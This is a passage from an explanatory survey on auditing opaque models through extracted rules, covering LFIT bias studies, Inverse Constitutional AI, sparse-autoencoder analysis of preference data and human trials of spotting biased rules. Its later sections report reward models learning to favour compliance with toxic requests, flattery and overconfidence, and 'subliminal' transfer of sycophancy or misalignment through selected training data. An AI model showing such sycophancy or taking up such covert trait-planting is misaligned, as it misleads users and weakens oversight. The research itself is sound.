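| 1 | If credit history and high income, then grant | If north, then grant |
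| 6 | If credit history and high income, then grant | If credit history and minority, then grant |
| 5 | If low income, then refuse | If south and majority, then refuse |
| 10 | If no credit history, then refuse | If no credit history, then refuse |

Both programs have all three properties, but the applicant's group appears in two of program B's four rules and in none of program A's. The tree doesn't use the group, so an auditor who received program B would wrongly suspect the lender of favouring the minority. With GULA, there would be no need to choose between the programs, but the output would include all seven minimal rules that explain at least one of these applicants, and three of them mention the group.

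Each program agrees with the tree on five of the other six applicants, so these applicants don't show which program is misleading. Program A wrongly refuses applicant 2, and Program B's rules conflict on applicant 8, who lives in the north and has no credit history. Ribeiro and colleagues settle such conflicts by weighting each rule by the number of observations it matches, but here both weights are 1.

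Testing the program instead of the model can mislead the auditor. If the auditor changes applicant 6 from minority to majority, program B's output changes from "grant" to "refuse", while the tree would still grant the loan. The program is guaranteed to match the tree only on the four records, which don't include the altered applicant. An auditor should therefore test altered applicants on the original model rather than the program.

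### The study of 24,000 synthetic CVs

Ortega and colleagues tested whether PRIDE could expose a known bias. They used FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic CVs. Each CV has 12 merit attributes, such as education, experience and knowledge of particular languages, as well as a gender, one of three ethnic groups and a photograph, which the researchers left out. A formula turns the merits into a score:

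score = β + α₁ × merit₁ + … + α₁₂ × merit₁₂

The α terms weight the merits, and β is a bonus unrelated to merit. In the unbiased version, β is 0 for everyone. In the gender-biased version, it is 0.2 for men and 0 for women, and in the ethnicity-biased version, it is 0, 0.15 or 0.3, depending on the ethnic group. The researchers converted the scores into four bands, numbered 0 to 3.

They ran PRIDE on 11 scenarios for each version. The smallest contained education, experience and either gender or ethnicity, and each later scenario added one more merit. The rules reproduced every score only when all 12 merits were present. With fewer, some CVs looked identical but had different scores.

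To measure bias, the researchers counted the rules that mention each gender and gave more weight to rules with higher scores. If n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of rules that mention men and conclude with a score of 1, 2 and 3, then:

weighted count for men = n₁ + 2n₂ + 3n₃

They did the same for women and each ethnic group, using the scenario with all 12 merits. These are the shares of the count for higher scores where adding the bias made the most difference:

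| Group in the rule's condition | Share without bias | Share with bias |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 48.8% | 78.1% |
| Women | 51.2% | 21.9% |
| Ethnic group 0 | 33.4% | 65.9% |
| Ethnic group 1 | 33.7% | 19.4% |
| Ethnic group 2 | 32.9% | 14.7% |

The shares were almost equal without bias and far apart with it, so the bonus affected the rules. But the rules may not show which group received it, because the paper assigns the bonuses of 0, 0.15 and 0.3 to ethnic groups 1, 2 and 3 but reports the results for groups 0, 1 and 2. If both lists are in the same order, the group whose share doubled received no bonus.

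One printed rule, from the smallest scenario of the gender-biased version, is also puzzling. It gives the top score to women with the highest level of education and an experience level of 3. By the third property, "female" must be necessary, so no man with the same education and experience got the top score, even though men had the bonus. Swapping the gender labels would explain this rule, but the rise from 48.8% to 78.1% would then apply to women.

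Two merits, one of them a language skill, appeared in more rules when the scores favoured men, a pattern the researchers were not looking for. FairCVdb's creators confirmed that they had randomly tied these merits to gender to imitate real social patterns, so PRIDE had detected two proxies for gender.

In the totals that the team published in 2021, adding the gender bias increased the number of rules that mention the language skill, a proxy, by 22%. The increase was 17% for the other proxy and 16% for gender itself, so an auditor who ranked attributes by this increase would have put gender third. The study's larger scenarios had the same problem, while gender stood out more in the smaller ones.

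### Counting rules without an unbiased version

All of these comparisons depend on having an unbiased version of the scores. A real auditor has one model and one set of decisions, and the counts are hard to interpret on their own. In the 2021 totals, many rules mention gender or ethnicity even when the scores ignore both:

| Attribute | Rules that mention it, unbiased scores | Rules that mention it, biased scores |
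|---|---|---|
| Gender | 992 of 2,200 (45%) | 1,150 of 2,449 (47%) |
| Ethnicity | 1,682 of 2,732 (62%) | 3,221 of 7,886 (41%) |

An auditor who found gender in 47% of the rules could not tell from this figure whether the scores were biased. The number of rules containing ethnicity nearly doubled, but their share fell because the total number of rules grew even faster. The bias therefore appears to increase the role of ethnicity when measured by the number of rules, but to reduce it when measured by their share.

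Gender probably appears in so many rules about unbiased scores for the same reason that the group appears in program B. PRIDE needs only some difference between a CV with a given score and the CVs without it, and gender can provide that difference by coincidence. There are many opportunities for coincidence because the 24,000 CVs cover only a tiny part of the possible CVs. The eight language skills, with four levels each, already allow 65,536 combinations before any other merit is counted.

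An auditor could make a rough substitute for the unbiased version by repeatedly shuffling the gender column at random and rerunning PRIDE. If the real data produced no more rules about gender than the shuffled data, the number of these rules would not be evidence of bias. But shuffling also breaks the link between gender and its proxies, so a difference could come from the proxies as well as from gender itself.

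Comparing men's and women's shares of the rules avoids some of this difficulty, because coincidences should affect both genders about equally. In the unbiased CVs, the shares were close to 50%. But the comparison works only if the two groups are similar in merit and size, as they were in the synthetic data. Real groups often differ in both.

### When rule counts point the wrong way

A count of rules gives a rule that decides one person's case the same weight as one that decides thousands. A share of 78.1% therefore doesn't mean that men got 78.1% of the high scores, and it doesn't show how many people's results, if any, the bonus changed.

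The direction can be wrong too. In 2021 the team also ran PRIDE on the Adult census file, using the 45,222 people with complete records. There was no opaque model this time, so the rules describe the data itself. The researchers concluded that the rules support the common belief that men and white people are more likely to have high incomes. Their published counts don't support this:

| Group in the rule's condition | High-income rules | Low-income rules | Share with high income |
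|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 82 | 169 | 33% |
| Women | 126 | 101 | 56% |
| White people | 334 | 452 | 42% |
| Other ethnic groups | 244 | 233 | 51% |

Women in this file have high incomes only about a third as often as men, yet if the table measured advantage, it would mean that women and ethnic minorities are better off. Mixed-up labels could explain the result for sex. They are unlikely to explain the result for ethnicity, because the group labelled white has by far the most rules, as expected for the largest group in the file.

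A more general explanation is that unusual cases need more rules. If most women in some occupation have low incomes, one broad rule can cover all of those women, while each of the few high earners may need a narrow rule. A group that rarely gets a good outcome could then have more rules for that outcome. White people have more rules than any other group for both high and low incomes, because there are more white people to describe.

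There are also too many rules to check by reading. PRIDE produced 7,735 rules for the analysis of sex, or one for every six people, and sex appeared in 478 of them. CART had summarised a model trained on the same file in three rules, but they got 9% of the model's predictions wrong. An exact learner can't accept errors in exchange for fewer rules, and a single mislabelled record can force it to add more.

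An auditor can judge the effect on people without any rules, by comparing the groups' rates of favourable outcomes. The rules are more useful afterwards, for finding which combinations of attributes account for any gap between groups.

### Weighting the rules and dividing numbers into bands

*Symbolic AI (LFIT) for XAI to handle biases* (Tello, de la Cruz and colleagues, 2023) addresses part of the counting problem by extending LFIT to weight each rule by the estimated number of people it covers. Each census record includes an estimate of how many people in the population it represents, and the extended program adds up these estimates for every rule.

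The weighted results for the census again associated high incomes with white men. Tello and colleagues call them much more accurate than the unweighted ones, but they had no correct values to compare them with. The weights may also depend on the order in which PRIDE finds the rules, because the researchers obtain them from the step in which each new rule removes the examples it explains. If a rule's weight counts only the examples that are left, a person covered by two rules counts only toward the earlier one. Counting everyone who meets each rule's condition would avoid this, although some people would then count toward several rules.

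The researchers mainly studied a different weakness: LFIT accepts only discrete values, so someone has to divide ages, incomes and scores into bands first. They compared two ways to do this on a dataset of Italian wines with 13 numerical attributes. One, called CAIM, chooses bands that fit the known outcomes. The other groups similar values without using the outcomes and requires the user to set the number of bands.

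With CAIM, which chose three bands for every attribute, LFIT classified 45 of 59 test wines correctly. The other method also got 45 right with two bands, but 42 with three and 36 with six. Colour intensity and three other attributes dropped out of the rules under CAIM, and two more swapped places in importance. In an audit, a proxy such as age or distance from home could drop out in the same way, so an auditor should try several sets of bands before concluding that a model ignores a numerical attribute.

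Tello and colleagues then repeated the CV study using bands from the second method instead of equal-width bands. They kept six bands for experience and four for the scores. Gender and ethnicity again showed the largest increases when the researchers added the corresponding bias. This suggests that the original result did not depend on where the band boundaries fell, although only one of the 12 merits needed bands and the number of bands stayed the same.

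Neither CV study measured how well the rules would imitate a model on new applicants. Ortega and colleagues gave PRIDE all the available CVs, including those normally kept for testing, to make the copy as exact as possible. PRIDE's design guarantees the resulting 100% match, so it is not comparable with the fidelity of CART or GridEx on held-back cases. LFIT with CAIM got nearly a quarter of the wines that Tello and colleagues held back wrong.

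## Rules in ordinary language drawn from text and preference data

LFIT and the tree-based extractors need data with columns, such as sex, district or score. The data used to train a chatbot mostly lacks such columns. Much of it is plain text, and some is preference data, in which each record holds a prompt, two answers and the annotator's choice between them. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, an opaque model that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The records don't include the annotators' reasons, so an auditor who wants rules has to create the columns first.

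Several methods do this with sentences such as "annotators prefer the longer answer". Their steps are roughly these:

1. Propose candidate statements, either by showing examples to a language model or by naming features that a neural network has learned.
2. Have a language model label each pair: the statement fits the first answer better, fits the second better, or doesn't apply.
3. Keep the statements that predict choices, ideally in pairs held back from the first step.
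4. Rank them.

Suppose the rule "annotators prefer the answer with a numbered list" applies to 300 of 1,000 pairs, and annotators chose the answer with the list in 195 of those. The rule's coverage is 30% (300/1,000), its confidence is 65% (195/300) and its support is 19.5% (195/1,000). The baseline for confidence is 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Following the rule where it applies and guessing on the other 700 pairs would predict about 195 + 350 = 545 choices correctly, or 54.5%, so even a fairly strong rule may explain little of a dataset.

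One common way to rank rules is to subtract incorrect predictions from correct ones, which here gives 195 − 105 = 90. A rule about length that covers 900 pairs with 56% confidence scores 504 − 396 = 108 and ranks higher, although the preference it describes is weaker. An auditor looking for a rare but serious fault should therefore sort by confidence as well.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, and a language model uses them to judge answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead infers principles from existing judgments. Its program, ICAI, takes one pair of answers at a time and prompts a language model to suggest principles that would explain the annotator's choice. It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies the remaining principles to the pairs.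 ICAI drops principles that don't help to predict the choices and, by default, those that apply to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions and keeps the top few as a "constitution".

The 10% minimum can cause the same problem as the minimum support in the Chicago mortgage study, because a preference about how answers portray a small minority may concern far fewer than 10% of the pairs.

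To test a constitution, the researchers gave it to a language model and asked it to make the choices again. The results are hard to interpret because language models already agree with most human choices. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, GPT-4o did about equally well with and without a constitution. The researchers therefore reversed all the choices and repeated the test. On 65 unseen pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one. This shows that ICAI can recover rules that the model would not have followed anyway. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing when given the same constitutions.

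The researchers also used ICAI to look for biases. They generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out suspicious ones by hand and tested those on about 13,000 pairs. Most of the pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on chatbots' answers, and PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics.

| Select the answer that… | Chatbot Arena: confidence (coverage) | PRISM: confidence (coverage) |
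|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) |
| provides a numbered list | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
| is overly general and vague | 26.8% (9.6%) | 26.1% (23.1%) |
| emphasizes neutrality over information | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) |

A confidence far below 50% is as informative as one far above it. For example, annotators rejected the vague answer about three times out of four. The first row needs more caution because 97% of pairs are unlikely to have contained an excessively long answer. The labelling model probably marked whichever answer was longer. If so, annotators mildly preferred longer answers, possibly because those contained more useful information.

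### Naming the features of a sparse autoencoder

ICAI can propose only what a language model notices in individual pairs. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, look for patterns across the whole dataset first. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that describes each input with a few active features from a longer list and learns to rebuild the input from them. The researchers' method, HypotheSAEs, has three steps:

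1. It converts each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings.
2. It uses a regression to select the features that best predict an outcome, such as a restaurant's rating.
3. It shows a language model texts in which a feature is strongly or weakly active, and asks what distinguishes them. It does this three times and keeps the description that best matches the feature.

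The researchers generated 20 statements for each of three datasets: Upworthy headlines, Yelp reviews and speeches in the US Congress. On held-out texts, 45 of the 60 statements were statistically significant predictors, compared with at most 24 for three rival methods. Processing the speeches cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes, while one rival method cost $70 and took 15 hours.

Two of the headline rules mention gender. Headlines about a woman's personal journey got more clicks, and so did headlines about a man. Together, the rules suggest that readers like stories about a person, though an auditor who saw only the first rule might suspect that readers favour stories about women.

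The regression selects a feature, but the auditor reads a sentence about it, and the two never match exactly. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can matter. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let the gap be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without something. Then:

gap for the sentence ≥ gap for the feature − (1 − m) / q

Here m is the share of texts with the feature that fit the sentence or the share of texts fitting the sentence that have the feature, whichever is smaller. The term q is the share of texts without the feature or the share that don't fit the sentence, whichever is smaller. If a feature is active in 10% of texts and has a gap of 0.30, and both matching shares are 90%, the sentence has a gap of at least 0.30 − 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.19. At 80% the guaranteed gap falls to 0.08, and at 70% no positive gap is guaranteed. HypotheSAEs therefore tests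 the finished sentences on new texts.

### What annotators chose in seven datasets

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to preference data. Their version, WIMHF, trains the autoencoder on the difference between the two answers' embeddings, so each feature describes a way answers differ. It uses 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active in any pair. A language model names each feature from five pairs, and another checks the name on 300 more. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

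The first steps don't use the annotators' choices. They show what a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair express the same values, annotators can't show a preference for different ones.

The researchers applied WIMHF to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the preferences that a developer might not want a model to learn (LMArena is the newer name of Chatbot Arena):

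| Dataset | An answer that… | Change in chance of being chosen | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points | 45% |
| Community Alignment | emphasizes sustainability | −34 points | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
| Reddit | gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points | 12% |

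The refusal rule was the most serious. The researchers read the pairs behind it and found that one answer correctly refused a toxic request, but voters overwhelmingly chose the other, which often complied.

After reading examples, the researchers concluded that annotators disliked mentions of sustainability because the prompts had nothing to do with it. The rule omits this context, so it looks like hostility to environmentalism, although three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could also fail to learn the context and penalise sustainability where it is relevant. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs so that the search for features accounts for circumstances the researcher specifies.

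The rules predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The rules achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. An auditor reading the rules for HH-RLHF would therefore see only a small part of what a reward model can learn from that dataset. On average, only about 20 of the 32 features got a name that passed the check, and WIMHF leaves the others out of its results.

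Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with ICAI on five datasets. Of WIMHF's top 50 rules, 43 were significant predictors, compared with 28 of ICAI's. ICAI missed the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena. Its rules were broader, and many remained significant alongside WIMHF's, so the methods can complement each other.

*FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that sparse autoencoders with different random starting points often learn different features. But Movva and colleagues trained two autoencoders on HH-RLHF and found that most features in one had a close match in the other, perhaps because 32 features leave less room for variation than the many thousands used to study language models.

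The unwanted preferences in the table concern style and safety, not protected groups. An auditor who suspects discrimination can write a statement, such as "assumes that the doctor is a man", and have a language model label the pairs, without waiting for a program to propose the right statement. Peng, Movva and colleagues likewise argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts and may be less effective for acting on known ones.

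Learned rules also depend on whose choices the data contains. In Community Alignment, annotators of different genders, ages and education levels differed in how much they disliked prose compared with lists. Lists were clearly more popular overall, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred prose. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices mostly learns the majority's taste. Rules mined from those choices don't show the disagreement either, so auditors need a record of each annotator's group to find it.

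### Depending on the model that applies the rules

A program can check whether an applicant lives in the south, but deciding whether an answer is "vague" takes judgment. If a language model makes that judgment badly, the measured confidence of a rule will be wrong. Suppose the model picks the wrong answer in a fifth of the pairs to which a statement applies, and its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' choices. A true confidence of 75% would then be measured as 65%, because 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65.

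Random mistakes make a rule look weaker, but a bias shared by the language model and the annotators can make a meaningless rule look strong. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices in AlpacaEval, so it must have agreed with about 73% of the real ones. If it responded to an unclear statement by marking the answer it preferred, that statement would get a confidence of about 73% regardless of its content. Language models also tend to favour long answers and answers similar to their own, as annotators sometimes do, so a preference for length could be mistaken for one for "thoroughness". An auditor can check for shared bias by adding a few statements that should be irrelevant and seeing whether they also predict choices.

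Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found that when two language models agreed that a principle applied to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured only about 73% of the time. A single model made the same choice 81% of the time when asked again, so only part of the disagreement between models is random.

A constitution is also an unordered set of rules, and it doesn't specify how to settle conflicts between them. Clifford and colleagues compared a language model given the whole constitution with a simple majority vote of the constitution's principles. They agreed on 73% of unseen pairs. The language model matched 64.5% of the annotators' choices, and the vote matched 60.7%. The researchers attribute some of this difference to the language model's own preferences, which aren't in the constitution.

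The revised method, ICAI+, discards weak principles early and rewrites middling ones using examples of where they fail. It raised the accuracy of the principles' vote to 64.6%, close to the language model's 65.5%, and the agreement between the two to 78%. An auditor could therefore use the vote, which anyone can check, with little loss of accuracy, although a language model still has to decide each principle's vote.

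### Predicting a choice without causing it

Annotators may choose answers with lists because they like lists or because better chatbots happen to write more of them, and the choices alone don't show which. Findeis and colleagues add that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well, and warn that someone could pick the one that reflects worst on a demographic group.

The cause may not matter for predicting what a model will learn, because a reward model can learn to reward lists in either case. Movva and colleagues tested how the refusal rule affects training by reversing the choices in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where that feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original data got 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions right, well below the 25% expected from guessing. One trained on the changed data got 46.2% right and did no worse on the other questions.

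An auditor with access to a reward model can directly test explanations of its scores. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model suggest why one answer scored higher than another. It then adds the suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall. Across three reward models, GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time. A model trained on the results of such tests did better, but still passed at most 48% of the time. Some failures may come from clumsy rewriting, but a plausible explanation is weak evidence by itself.

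### Traits that readers cannot see in the data

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of a reward model's biases to the earlier training of the language model it is built on, rather than to the preference data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five high-quality reward models were still biased with respect to length, flattery, overconfidence and the order of answers. The last of these biases depends on an answer's position, so a rule about the answer's content can't describe it.

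Other traits do come from the data, but a reader can't see them there. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues showed this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They told one language model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model on these numbers, with no mention of cats. The second model sometimes took on the obsession, and in one case answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

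The effect occurs in paraphrased text as well as in numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), models with a favourite animal paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals. Training on the paraphrases made other models name dolphins 19 percentage points more often and eagles 11 points more often, but had no significant effect for owls.

A trait may leave statistical traces in the data. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) compares models that continue the same numbers using the same random draws, so their outputs differ only where the trait changes a choice. Models told to love large animals tended to produce higher numbers, and those told to love small, slow animals tended to produce lower ones. A sentence about the data could describe that tendency, but readers would not connect it with a preference for certain animals.

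The LoRA paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of training that uses less compute because it adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model. That would narrow the risk, but the researchers could not examine how OpenAI trains the models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect.

Preference data can also carry hidden traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) scored about 740,000 existing pairs by how much an instruction to be sycophantic, or to be misaligned, increased a model's preference for the chosen answer. The researchers used these scores to select 25,000 pairs. Training on them strengthened the trait more than training on randomly selected pairs did, and the effect also transferred to different models. An auditor reading the selected pairs individually could find ordinary answers with their original labels, because the trait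 comes from which pairs the researchers selected.

The same paper presents a partial remedy, SALVE, which searches for a written instruction that would account for the data. It recovered instructions that reflected the hidden traits. An auditor can also look for such traits by questioning the trained model, as Cloud and colleagues did when they asked it to name its favourite animal. This requires the auditor to know which questions to ask.

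## How well people and language models spot a biased rule

Whatever method an auditor uses to obtain a list of rules, someone has to read it and recognise the harmful ones. Readers did this in a well-known medical case from the 1990s, before anyone used the model on patients, but later experiments have been less encouraging.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, the networks had an AUC of 0.86 (guessing scores 0.5), compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each attribute a weight.

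Another model consisted of rules that people could read, though it was less accurate than the neural networks. One of its rules was "if history of asthma, then lower risk". Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked the doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger for pneumonia patients, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent them home without that treatment.

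The team decided not to use the neural network, which had almost certainly learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct that, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but they worried about what else it might have learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received more intensive care, for example, the network might treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk, and nobody would know. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

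Caruana remarks that nobody needs a medical background to question the asthma rule. Explaining it, however, took knowledge that the data lacked. The pneumonia dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed has 46 attributes, including age, heart rate and X-ray findings, but none describes the treatment a patient received in hospital. The doctors knew about the treatment from experience, but their explanation was still partly a guess, and the data couldn't confirm it.

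A reader also had to know what the model was for. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting its costs would want to keep the asthma pattern, because it makes the predictions more accurate. The same pattern is dangerous in a model that helps decide which patients to admit.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. The model adds together the effects of individual attributes and ten pairs of attributes. A curve for each attribute shows how much each value raises or lowers the predicted risk, and people could read and edit these curves. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846.

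The new model learned the asthma pattern too. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk, and the researchers suspect that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. (Caruana's 2017 account mentions heart disease instead of lung disease.) The 1990s rules did not include these two patterns, so the doctors who caught the asthma rule could not have caught them.

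The predicted risk on the age curve jumps at about 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The second could mean that doctors treated patients over 85 differently, or it could be an artefact of the model. An auditor looking for age discrimination would want to know which, but couldn't tell from the curve alone because it would look the same in both cases.

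### A harmful default rule

The asthma rule was easy to question because it contradicted common knowledge and made sense on its own. A discriminatory list may contain no such rule. Suppose a lender uses this one:

1. If permanent job, then grant.
2. If savings above €5,000, then grant.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

The lender receives applications from 100 men and 100 women. In each group, 60 people have a permanent job and 60 have the savings, so an auditor who checks the two conditions separately finds no difference between men and women. But 50 of the women with savings also have a permanent job, compared with only 30 of the men. The first rule already applies to those people, so the second rule can help only 10 more women, compared with 30 more men.

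| Rule | Men who meet the condition | Women who meet the condition | Men the rule decides | Women the rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If permanent job, then grant | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| If savings above €5,000, then grant | 60 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Otherwise, refuse | – | – | 10 | 30 |

The lender refuses three times as many women as men, and the disparate impact ratio is 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78. The disadvantage comes from how the two conditions overlap, and it falls on the applicants the default rule covers. Neither condition is a proxy for sex by itself. The heatmap of rules and groups described earlier would show the disadvantage, but a reader could not work it out from the list alone.

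The default rule gets harder to interpret as the list gets longer. A person reaches it by failing at least one condition in every earlier rule. Ten earlier rules with three conditions each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to choose one failed condition from each rule. Many of these combinations may be impossible or describe the same people, but nobody could check them all by reading. Ten rules is not many, since REMI produced 97 for a hiring program with only two inputs.

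### When seeing the model makes its errors harder to notice

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people correct a model's mistakes better when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same predictions. Some participants also saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight attributes, while others were told only which attributes it used.

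In the first experiment, people who saw the two-attribute formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw no formula, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, produced the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's price.

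The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the strange apartment. The later experiments support this:

- When participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the price.
- When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference essentially disappeared as well.

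Too much detail also made the model harder to understand. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-attribute formula guessed the model's predictions less accurately than any other group, including people who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but both experiments showed the same pattern.

The participants were members of the public who priced apartments one at a time, whereas an auditor reads a list of rules. The researchers designed the misleading apartment by reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. A visible model can therefore help someone who is looking for cases it will get wrong. An auditor can look for such cases in the same way, and can write down what a fair rule would look like before reading the list.

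### Looking for an unknown fault

The doctors in the pneumonia project did not know in advance that asthma would be a problem. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well people find a fault they have not been warned about. They trained image classifiers to rely on irrelevant signals, such as a tag added to the picture. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier.

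The researchers told one group that the model might rely on irrelevant signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw either the predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation as well. These are the median ratings for the faulty model, from 1 (definitely would not recommend it) to 5 (definitely would):

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Important parts of the image highlighted | 3 | 3 |
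| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, the explanations made people less enthusiastic about the faulty model but did not lead them to reject it. Some of the drop in enthusiasm was general caution, since people who saw the influential training images without a warning also gave a sound model a 3. Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores tended to reject the faulty model. Someone must choose a concept to test before the method can produce those scores, so it can confirm a suspected problem but does not suggest what to test for.

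Explanations can also raise false alarms. In separate tests without participants, the highlighting methods often marked the tag as important in models that did not rely on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown faults, but it evaluates the explanation methods, not the people who use them.

Rules have an advantage over highlighted images because they name the features they use. But the reader must still recognise that a feature is irrelevant or stands in for a protected group, and can overlook an unfamiliar proxy as easily as an unfamiliar tag in an image.

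### Readers who disagree about what is unfair

Even when readers understand what a model does, they may disagree about whether it is fair. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 online workers to judge a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The model used race as well as age, the type of charge and earlier convictions. Half of the workers judged a version trained on the original data, and the other half a version trained on data the researchers had processed to reduce racial bias.

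Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation and rated the fairness of six predictions. In two of these, the defendant was close enough to the borderline that race could decide the outcome. On average, participants rated those two as less fair than the others, and the original model as less fair than the processed one.

The most effective of the four types of explanation stated that the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been of another race. A list of the model's weights, shown as plus and minus signs, was less effective at exposing these cases, although it is the closest of the four to a list of rules. The list describes the whole model, so readers had to work out for themselves when race would change the prediction.

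However, the explicit statement about race lowered the ratings only among people who already thought it unfair to use race. The third of participants who considered its use fair or were neutral did not rate the original model as less fair than the processed one. This finding is tentative because the explicit statement's effect on ratings of the original model became statistically significant only after the researchers added participants' opinions to the analysis, and each combination of model and explanation had only about 20 participants. Still, an organisation that wants consistent audits should decide which features are unacceptable before anyone reads the rules.

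A more recent experiment, reported in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026), used a model with a single blatantly discriminatory rule. The model predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam, the qualifying test for lawyers, and that everyone else would pass. Without seeing the rule, the 83 participants looked at eight candidates with the model's predictions and judged whether each would pass.

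One group got little more than the candidates' profiles and the predictions. Another also got statistics about the model's accuracy, and a third got those statistics plus charts of each candidate's attributes and details of similar candidates. All of this information was correct, but none of it helped anyone assess whether the model was fair. For example, readers could be misled by the model's 93.7% accuracy if they didn't know that predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time. The details of similar candidates included their real exam results but not the model's predictions, which hid the fact that it predicted that every Black man would fail.

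Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than the group that saw the least did. In that group, 43% mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. Only three participants came close to identifying what the model used, and nobody worked out the full rule.

The extra information affected judgements of fairness less than it affected trust. It significantly improved ratings of the model's racial fairness, but not of its gender bias, overall bias or ethics. The study shows that a detailed report can reassure people without revealing the rule. It doesn't show that people would miss the rule if they could read it, since it would fit on one line. A table of predictions by race and sex would have exposed the rule immediately, with a pass rate of 0% for Black men and 100% for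 every other group.

### DiscriLens and other ways to show group figures

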